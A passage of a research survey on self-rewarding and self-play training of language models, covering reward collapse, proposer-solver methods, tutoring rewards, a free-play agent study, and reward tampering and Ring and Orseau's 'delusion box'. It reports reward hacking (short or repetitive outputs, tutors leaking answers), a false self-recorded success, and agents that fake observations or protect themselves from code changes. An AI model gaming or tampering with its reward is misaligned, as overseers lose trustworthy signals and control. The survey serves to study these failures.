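Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty, not the weight of a bonus as in earlier sections. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to be the same for every response y, so

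π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the vote held fixed, r is 1 for every response that gives the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, Z cancels from its odds:

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Suppose the majority answer starts at 40% and β = 1. Its odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. One round multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, which raises them to 1.81 and the probability to 64%. If this new policy becomes the reference for another round, the odds rise to 4.93 and the probability to 83%. The table adds a rival answer that starts at 35%.

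| | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Rival answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Two rounds raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 83% if the majority answer is right, but lower it from 35% to 10% if the rival is.

If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, the optimum would remain at 64% no matter how long training lasted. But the penalty is often too weak for a fixed reference to make much difference. For example, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.005. With a vote reward, that would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰, so the optimum would be practically 100% even with a fixed reference.

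He and colleagues turn the calculation into a theorem about repeated training. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. They conclude that this probability approaches 100% and that the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The first assumption is reasonable if the model draws many samples, but if it draws eight and the top two answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, the second will often win the vote. The second assumption doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because a probability that rose from 40% to 45%, then 47.5%, and so on towards 50% would satisfy it. The stated rate applies if each round reaches its optimum, but real training takes one small step at a time, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its speed.

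Lu and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to show that a confidence reward can make accuracy on a question rise and then fall, whereas with a fixed majority it can only move in one direction. The model has three kinds of response: wrong and unsure, right and fairly sure, and wrong and very sure. Training multiplies the probability of the fairly sure responses by e^θ and that of the very sure ones by e^(2θ), then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. θ grows as training continues.

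| θ | Wrong, unsure | Right, fairly sure | Wrong, very sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

Correct responses become more likely at first because the model is less confident in most of the alternatives. Later, an error that was too rare to matter at the start overtakes them.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, training with a majority-voting reward worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned four settings, including the sampling temperature and the strength of the penalty, across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the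 most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

They describe three kinds of collapse:

- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded gradually and kept their accuracy longest.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. If every token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%.
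- The entropy-based rewards, which average over tokens, led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repeat almost perfectly, so padding a response with repeats raises its average.

He et al. suggest that averaging over tokens would reduce the pressure towards short responses. Jin et al.'s results on programming problems suggest that this isn't enough. All four of their confidence rewards were averages, yet between steps 10 and 100 responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and became more repetitive. Responses from a model trained with real tests stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

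The early gains did not last. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the low-entropy reward reached 16.6% at step 30, while training with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. The score with the self-certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Part of the early gain may have come from more responses finishing within the limit of 8,192 tokens, since the original responses were close to it. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, training with real tests reached 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best confidence reward. Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to real tests did no better than using real tests throughout.

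He and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the log probability of its responses as the reward. Two copies went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The other 22 became more likely to give the answer they already gave most often. The outcome depended largely on whether the response with the highest reward was usually right.

### When it is safe to use

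He and colleagues trained with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, and found the same difference between 32 and 512 each time. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model trained on 32 problems memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

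The model did not collapse even when it was trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. It became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two other sets of problems rose. Using majority votes to adapt a model to a small test set is therefore fairly safe for its general ability, but doesn't make its answers to that test set correct.

How long a model takes to collapse can indicate how well it would learn from true answers. He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This ranged from step 14 to step 195, and models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. The test needed no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models on true answers.

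He and colleagues also rewarded the model according to its own judgment of whether its solutions were correct. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a player has to search for a solution but can check it with arithmetic alone. Both models tested became more accurate with this reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

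He et al. count this as an external reward because it relies on answers being easier to check than to find. But the model still checked the answers itself, without a calculator, so the test shows that a model can usefully grade its own work on tasks where it already checks reliably. The test provides little evidence about essays or long proofs.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards bring out what a model already knows but can't keep adding to it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that the number of questions with a correct majority rises during training, which wouldn't happen if voting only strengthened each question's most common answer. TTRL raised the majority accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's average accuracy after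 training was also higher than its majority accuracy before training.

Their explanation is that all the questions in a batch share one update. At typical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether errors from different questions push the model the same way. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times a single push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. Correct votes share a direction, perhaps towards more careful reasoning, and wrong votes mostly do not, so the errors largely cancel.

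Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing updates from votes and from true answers on the same responses. In five models, the two updates had the same expected direction, within the margin of error. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the update from votes still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of those. The researchers also flipped 30% of the rewards based on true answers. Random flips left the direction unchanged, but the direction was lost when they chose the flips by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

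This helps explain why confidence rewards can collapse so quickly. If short responses earn more on every question, the errors all push training the same way and a larger batch can't cancel them. It also shows that the ceiling does not apply to each question separately, because practice on one question can correct another. He and colleagues also saw a small case of this: training on six problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected two other problems. But the same kind of reward had already corrected those two when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable tests.

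There may still be a ceiling for the model as a whole. Wilson and colleagues found that training on true answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on problems outside the training set. Two training runs can also start in the same direction and later diverge. Voting should fail when answers share an error, as with a common misconception. Wilson and colleagues also expect it to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, although He and colleagues' runs repeated the same 32 problems hundreds of times without a collapse.

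### Combining two internal rewards

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines self-certainty with the softer form of voting because the two fail in different ways. With self-certainty alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. With voting alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between training steps 120 and 140, as responses grew longer and final answers converged on one dominant answer.

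The method rescales each reward within its group of responses before averaging them, because self-certainty would otherwise dominate. This alone delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

Joarder and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the probability of certain tokens. To choose them, they multiplied two quantities for each token: how far its log probability is above the batch average, and how far its response's score is above average. A large product often means that a token is already likely and that training is about to make it more so. The penalty applies only to the 2% of tokens with the largest products.

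With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy after 340 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model kept 95.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model kept its peak accuracy through 240 steps, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 97.8% of its peak through 200 steps. When trained with self-certainty alone, the first three models ended at zero accuracy.

This is good evidence that the method delays collapse but not that it prevents it, and Joarder and colleagues don't claim that it does. They ran each setting once, and their longest runs covered about 43,000 questions, counting repeats. He and colleagues' most stable run covered about 68,000 before it collapsed. The results also don't suggest that the method removes the ceiling. At step 160, both smaller models scored below versions trained on true answers on all three mathematics and general reasoning tests. On MATH-500, for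 example, the smallest model scored 51.6%, compared with 55.2% for the version trained on true answers.

### Selecting which responses to learn from

Lu and colleagues keep self-certainty as the only signal but use it more selectively. A response can have a high average because the model is extremely sure of a few tokens, so their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares responses at several levels of certainty:

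1. It sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread over the whole ranking.
2. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. Responses shorter than 550 tokens don't affect the update, and neither do groups in which every response has the same reward.

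Lu and colleagues trained three models for 115 steps, about one pass through 7,420 problems. Qwen3-1.7B trained with plain self-certainty reached 73.4% accuracy at step 30 and fell to zero by step 80, while its self-certainty kept rising. Among the filtering methods tested, SIF lost 0.7 percentage points between its peak and its last checkpoint, while discarding short responses without the two rounds of comparison lost 4 points. The responses that SIF kept were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full batch, so the filter picks slightly better examples without seeing the correct answers.

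The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Before training | SIF, last checkpoint | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training on true answers with two of the three models, but this doesn't show that it removes the ceiling. One pass through the problems is probably too short to reach the limit of what a model can learn from true answers. SIF also filters out short responses, while the comparison run did not, so part of the advantage may come from the filter. A fairer test would apply the same length rule to both. Lu and colleagues also adapted two models to unlabelled test questions for 80 steps, and the gains lasted to the end. Their evidence supports a delay over these short runs, and they don't guarantee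 stability in longer ones.

### Adding self-judgement to a task reward

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, keep the external check and use the model's judgement to fill the gaps between its results. They tested their method, Self-Guide, on text-based tasks such as finding objects in a house or shopping on a website, where the task reward comes only at the end. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It reads this assessment when choosing the action, and the label also becomes a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total is

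R = R_task + λ · Σ r_t

where r_t is the reward for the label at step t and λ sets its weight.

With λ = 1, this creates the same incentive to delay as the loop beside the exit. The shopping task allows 15 actions. If every action is labelled positive, an agent that succeeds in five actions earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and an agent that fails after 15 also earns 1.5. Wang and colleagues recognise that their reward is not potential-based and could pull the policy away from the task, so they limit when it applies. Over 100 training steps, λ is zero until step 40, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80.

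On the shopping task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the task reward alone succeeded 32.0% of the time. Letting it read its own assessments, without any reward for them, raised this to 49.2%, and adding the scheduled reward raised it to 56.3%. Most of the improvement came from writing and reading the assessments rather than from being rewarded for them. The schedule also mattered, since success was only 39.7% when the full reward applied from the first step and 53.2% when the reward stayed on until the end.

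Self-Guide doesn't have the same ceiling, because the task reward keeps adding information about what works. Its results therefore don't show that self-judgement could remove the ceiling without a task reward. They also don't show whether self-judgement would collapse over a longer period, since it had full weight for only 20 steps and the last 20 steps used the task reward alone.

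## Language models that set their own tasks

The language models in the previous section graded their own answers, but people had collected the questions. In other methods, the model writes the questions too. If it can keep writing useful ones, training doesn't have to stop when human-written problems run out. The designers still have to decide what makes a question useful, which they do by choosing how to reward the model for writing one.

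### Proposer and solver

These methods train two roles, often with the same model in both. The proposer writes tasks and the solver attempts them. A typical round runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. A filter discards those that are malformed.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, for example eight.
4. Each attempt is marked right or wrong by a program, an answer key from the proposer, or a vote among the solver's own answers.
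5. The solver trains on these marks, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
6. The proposer receives a reward for each task and trains on that.

The proposer's reward is the difficult part of the design. Rewarding the proposer whenever the solver fails would teach it to write impossible tasks, while rewarding it whenever the solver succeeds would teach it to write trivial ones.

### Difficulty, uncertainty and improvement

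One solution is to reward medium difficulty with p(1 − p), the rule that some agents use to choose among existing goals. Here p is the solver's success rate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 − p instead, with no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the two rewards are:

| Correct attempts | p(1 − p) | *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|
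| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A very hard task usually earns nothing because the solver fails all eight attempts, even though the last column seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves. A task with a true success rate of p earns (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ on average, which peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%. With more attempts per task, the peak moves towards harder tasks.

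R-Zero, a system by Huang and colleagues, rewards the solver's uncertainty instead. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the formula, in which m is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer:

r = 1 − 2·|m − 1/2|

If four of eight answers are 12 and the others differ, m is 1/2 and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. If all eight are 12, it earns 0. The reward is the same whether or not 12 is correct, so R-Zero needs no answer key. The solver also trains on the most common answer, so it risks the collapse that majority voting can cause. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* argues that uncertainty is a poor guide for an agent that must learn when to use tools, because a confusing problem may not need a tool.

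Other methods reward the proposer for the solver's measured improvement. The solver trains on the proposed tasks and then takes a test on other problems, and the proposer's reward is the change in the solver's score. *CPMobius* (2026) takes this approach with a "coach" that writes tasks and a "player" that attempts them. The algorithm requires a validation set, although the paper's title describes the method as data-free. SOAR, described below, tests the solver on real problems that it can't yet solve.

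### A question with a random answer

Like an agent that chooses goals by difficulty, a proposer can favor coin flips. If it asks whether a coin will land heads or tails, and a program grades every attempt against a new flip, the success rate p stays at 50%.

| Reward for the proposer | At first | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Absolute Zero*, eight attempts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
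| R-Zero | 1 | 0, if the solver always says heads |
| Measured improvement | 0 | 0 |

If the task is to guess a coin flip, both difficulty rewards can continue forever. R-Zero's reward starts at its maximum if the solver's answers are evenly split, but it stops if training on the votes teaches the solver to say "heads" every time, even though the solver has learned nothing about the coin. The reward for improvement is zero on average, because training on random grades doesn't improve the solver.

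A filter could catch a literal coin flip by running the task twice and comparing the results. It would miss the question "Is the SHA-256 hash of this sentence an even number?" because a hash function scrambles text into a number that is always the same for the same text. A computer can find the answer immediately, but a model that can't run code has to guess. As long as it guesses both answers about equally often, every new sentence gives the proposer another question with p near 50%. An external check can confirm the answer, but not whether the solver can learn anything from the question.

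### One cycle of *Absolute Zero*

*Absolute Zero* uses programming tasks, so that Python can check them. Each task has a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles the even numbers in a list and then adds up the whole list. One cycle would run as follows:

1. The model receives a task type, here deduction, and a few of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different. It writes the program and the input [3, 4, 6].
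2. Python runs the program. A crash would rule the task out, but the program returns 3 + 8 + 12 = 23, which becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model, now as the solver, sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. Suppose two of its eight attempts give 23.
4. Python compares each answer with 23. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and one in the wrong format −1.
5. The success rate is 25%, so the model earns 0.75 for proposing the task.
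6. The model trains on both roles together, and the task joins a store of examples for later rounds.

There are two other task types. In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Here [23] would also work, because 23 is odd, and running the program confirms it. In induction, the solver sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

Python computes the answers, so the proposer can't gain by supplying a wrong answer key. The "zero" in the name means people supply no training questions. The model has still already learned from human text and code, and Zhao and colleagues chose the task types and the reward formulas. The proposer's reward measures only the task's current difficulty, although they describe it as a measure of expected improvement.

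Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen models of several sizes. Their system's average score over coding and mathematics was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of earlier models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. A general model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 points in mathematics and a version specialised in code gained 15.2, although both had practised only on programs. Code models trained by reinforcement learning on human-chosen problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models benefited more, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

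This is good evidence that self-written tasks can replace human-written ones where a program can check the answers. The totals don't separate the effect of the proposer's reward from that of practising on many checked programs. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, and they call for work on safer training.

### Rewarding measured improvement

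Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, introduced SOAR for problems that a model never solves, where ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to work with. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in three collections of competition mathematics, and kept only the problems it failed every time. They put half of these aside for the final test. A teacher and a student start as copies of the same model, and each round has five steps:

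1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. A copy of the student trains on each set for ten updates, with eight questions in each.
3. SOAR tests the trained copies and the original student on 64 hard problems from the training half.
4. Each set earns the accuracy of its trained copy minus the accuracy of the original student. Every question in the set receives this reward, and the teacher trains on it.
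5. The student returns to its starting point. If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best trained copy becomes the new starting point.

A rise of 0.01 is less than one extra correct answer in 64, so chance can easily hide real improvement. SOAR therefore trains several students on each set and averages their results.

On the hard problems from the MATH collection, the generated questions quadrupled the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and doubled the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. On those from HARP, these chances rose twofold and 1.5-fold, respectively. Training directly on the hard problems helped only marginally. SOAR also did better than teachers trained with the intrinsic rewards of earlier self-play methods. Those teachers tended to become unstable or to write increasingly similar questions. The generated questions also helped with hard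 problems from a collection not used to train the teacher.

Sundaram and colleagues base these conclusions on more than 600 runs, but all with one small model. The gains are multiples of a very low baseline, so a fourfold rise doesn't mean the student can solve most of the problems.

The teacher could write useful questions without being able to solve the hard problems. Clear structure and suitable difficulty mattered more than correct answers, and the questions helped even when most of the teacher's own answers to them were wrong. So a system may not need to check each practice question if it has a reliable test of improvement. SOAR tests improvement on real problems with known answers, and the choice of those problems determines which questions earn reward.

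A teacher doesn't have to be better than its student overall, either. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a software agent with a teacher that solved 192 of 688 repair tasks, while the student solved 195 before training. After training, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The net gain is only 13 tasks, and some of the new successes may be luck, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next.

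Induction Labs, an AI company, also claims to have trained a model on experience that the model itself generated.

### The cost, and a probe as a substitute

Estimating a question's difficulty requires the solver to attempt it several times, while measuring improvement requires training the solver on the questions first. If SOAR used four question sets and four students for each set, a single teacher update would require 16 training runs, or 160 student updates, and 200 rounds would require 32,000 student updates. SOAR therefore limits each run to ten updates, so questions that help only after longer training may receive no reward.

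Even difficulty is expensive to measure for software agents, because one attempt can take tens of minutes. At half an hour each, eight attempts at 1,000 candidate tasks would take 4,000 hours. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replace most of these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Their method, PROPEL, has four stages:

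1. A generator writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times.
2. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and the probe learns to predict from its activations whether the solver will succeed on one to three of eight attempts.
3. The generator trains with the probe's score as its reward. Invalid tasks receive a fixed penalty.
4. The real solver attempts a sample of new tasks, to test whether their difficulty has changed.

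In the software version, the generator adds a bug to a real program and the solver has to repair it. Wolf and colleagues gave the solver three attempts at each bug and aimed for one or two successes. The table shows the share of generated tasks in the target range.

| Tasks | Solver | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.3% | 12.6% |
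| Software bugs | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

PROPEL roughly doubled the share while using less than half as many solver attempts as training with a live solver. The figures come from real attempts rather than the probe's predictions. The software result covers programs that neither the probe nor the generator had seen in training, but it comes from a single run.

The generator can also exploit biases in the probe's scores. With a single fixed probe, the generator's tasks converged on one topic. Wolf and colleagues reduced this problem by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores, which kept most of the gain.

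The probe lets difficulty be estimated with less compute, but it doesn't measure improvement. A four-option question with a random answer would fall in the range of one to three successes in eight about 79% of the time. Unlike MAGELLAN, a probe for one fixed solver also has no older predictions to compare with newer ones.

### Teaching or telling

A reward for improvement also depends on the test used to measure it. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained language models to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. Like SOAR's teacher, the tutor earns reward when the student improves, but it doesn't choose the problems. The student is a Llama model with fixed weights, so it can learn only from the text of the conversation.

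If the student retakes the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, the tutor can earn the most by stating the answer. Macina and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They test the student on a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and hide everything the tutor wrote. The student sees only its own side of the conversation. The reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

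gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student whose success rate rises from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25. If the rate falls, the gain is the difference between the two rates.

This test removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but a tutor model with 4 billion parameters still did so in 61% of conversations. When Macina and colleagues added a penalty for giving away solutions or making false statements, this fell to 31%, while the student's gain hardly changed (0.25, compared with 0.23 without the penalty). With the penalty but without the new version of the problem, the tutor gave away 47% of solutions. The test alone was therefore not enough, because giving away solutions did not reduce the tutor's reward without the penalty.

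Macina and colleagues ran each of these comparisons once, at one model size and with a simulated student, so the exact percentages are uncertain. SOAR's teacher can't pass on the answers to the hard problems, because it never sees those problems.

The length of the test period also matters. In a larger tutor with 27 billion parameters, requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, while requests for independent work disappeared. Independent work may help with later problems, but the conversation and the reward covered only one problem.

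### Thirty hours on an island

Each of these systems has a formula for deciding which tasks or moves are worthwhile. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent does without such a formula. They gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island, with no task, reward or measure of success. They ran 13 separate agents for 30 hours each without training any weights, so the agents could learn over the long run only by keeping notes.

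The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which was called the Spire. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and restored the island but kept the agent's files. One file recorded events, and another held techniques and beliefs about the world.

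The agents did get some guidance. A file described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to "just continue doing whatever you want to do". Agents also got a reminder to update their notes before each reset.

The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested how objects moved. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire. One agent, which had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, never got onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out shapes on the ground.

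The agents also had to judge their own success. One wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded ten successful cycles and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 cycles, which the program completed in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to go up and come down. Its program had been catching most of the blocks before they could fly away. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It found this error itself, but the false record about jumping remained.

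To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four goals that the agents had not known about in advance. The researchers compared these agents with 13 new ones that had empty notes but were otherwise identical. Each agent had one hour per goal.

| Goal | After 30 hours | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two, with a maximum of 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, with a maximum of 6 |
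| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. Experience could also make an agent perform worse. In the last test, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any fresh agent's.

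Cloos and colleagues then chose three experienced agents, deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's notes, and compared the edited agents with intact copies. Each version attempted every goal five times.

- Without its notes on making blocks with the rock, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Its other scores did not change.
- Another agent had learned to throw while jumping, which adds the speed of the jump to the throw. Without these notes, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But it put more objects there in the second test, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.
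- A third agent wrongly believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks. Its tallest tower became significantly higher when the researchers deleted this belief.

These deletions are strong evidence that the notes caused the changes in those three agents. They don't show how often notes help or hurt in general, because all five attempts test the same set of notes.

Six agents had discovered the jumping throw during their 30 hours, and the researchers hadn't known it was possible. A coding model had added the rule that allowed it while writing the simulator. In early trials, some agents had read the island's source code, so Cloos and colleagues blocked access to it in the main runs. The agents therefore had to make such discoveries through experience.

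The researchers also ran five agents without the file describing them as curious and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests the description was not necessary, although five runs could be too few to detect a moderate effect. These agents still had the instructions in the notes files and still received the automatic messages to continue.

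The choice of model made a much clearer difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of activities, even with the description. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The tendency to invent activities may therefore come largely from a model's earlier training, in which people already influenced what it would do when left alone.

The later tests show that 30 hours on the island helped with three of the four goals. They don't show that free choice was the reason, because the fresh agents had no experience of the island. Testing that would require a comparison with agents that spent the same 30 hours on assigned practice.

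## When an agent can influence how it is scored

One agent on the island found that its juggling record was false and cancelled it. No reward depended on the record, so the agent lost no reward by cancelling it. An agent trained to maximise a score would lose reward by correcting such an error, and if its actions can affect the scoring, it may gain reward by causing more errors.

### Gaming and tampering

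Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, so at each step the agent receives the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. An agent in such a world could get reward it hasn't earned in three ways:

- It could exploit a badly written rule. If the rule paid 1 each time a diamond entered the goal area, the agent could push the same diamond in and out.
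- It could change the rule. If the value of a rock is a number that the agent can reach, it could change the number from −1 to 1 and collect rocks too.
- It could change what the rule observes. If the reward depends on a camera image, the agent could tape a picture of a diamond to the lens.

Exploiting a bad rule is usually called gaming. Everitt and colleagues call the other two reward tampering, because they interfere with the process that produces the reward. Where that process begins depends on what the designers intended. For example, a tile that changes the value of rocks is an ordinary part of the grid unless the designers meant it to be part of the reward function.

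An older term for tampering is wireheading. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, which became so attached to the stimulation that they neglected food and sleep. A software equivalent may be possible in some versions of *Super Mario*, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

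### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device that gives an agent complete control over its observations. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program d. The world produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o). If d replaces the reward in every observation with 1, the agent gets the maximum reward whatever happens in the world.

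They asked which of four idealised agents would use this "delusion box". All four have unlimited computing power and consider every program that might describe their world, but each maximises something different.

The reward-seeking agent maximises the reward in its observations, which is at most 1 per step. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the agent can't earn more than 1. It will therefore use the box once

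P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be only about 67% sure that it has a box.

The goal-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with every step of delay. Suppose the real goal takes 20 steps, while the box can produce convincing observations in 3. Using the box is worthwhile if P is above 2³⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 131,000.

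The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 for every correct prediction. It can set the box to show the same image forever and predict that image every time.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible worlds. Its utility is minus the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit everything it has observed. If an observation rules out four of eight equally likely worlds, the agent's utility rises from −1 to −0.5. An observation that the agent wrote itself fits every world containing a box, so it rules out none of them. The agent has to observe what is outside the box to find out which of those worlds it is in.

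Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that plans with full knowledge of its true world, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They describe their results as statements and arguments, not theorems. The knowledge-seeking agent would leave the delusion box alone, but it could still get stuck on a noisy TV. Its possible worlds are deterministic programs, so it treats each result of a coin flip as a fact about the world, and every flip rules out about half of the remaining probability.

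If the world can rewrite the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent that already gets the maximum reward from a box can lose only the code that keeps using the box. In a simple case, Ring and Orseau find that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. It can also keep watching for threats, because it only has to fake the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to fake their other observations too, so they can't see threats.

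### Would a learning-progress reward resist the box?

An agent rewarded for learning progress resembles a knowledge-seeking agent but has only part of its protection. Once the world model has learned an unchanging image, that image gives no more progress, so the agent has no lasting reason to freeze its observations as the prediction-seeking agent does. It could still use the box to gain reward in other ways.

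One is for the agent to generate new patterns for itself to learn. The idealised knowledge-seeking agent knows exactly what its own program will show, but a practical world model is usually a neural network that needs many examples to learn a new pattern, even one produced by another part of the same agent. Like the television with endless learnable puzzles, the box could therefore keep supplying easy patterns that each earn as much reward as a real discovery.

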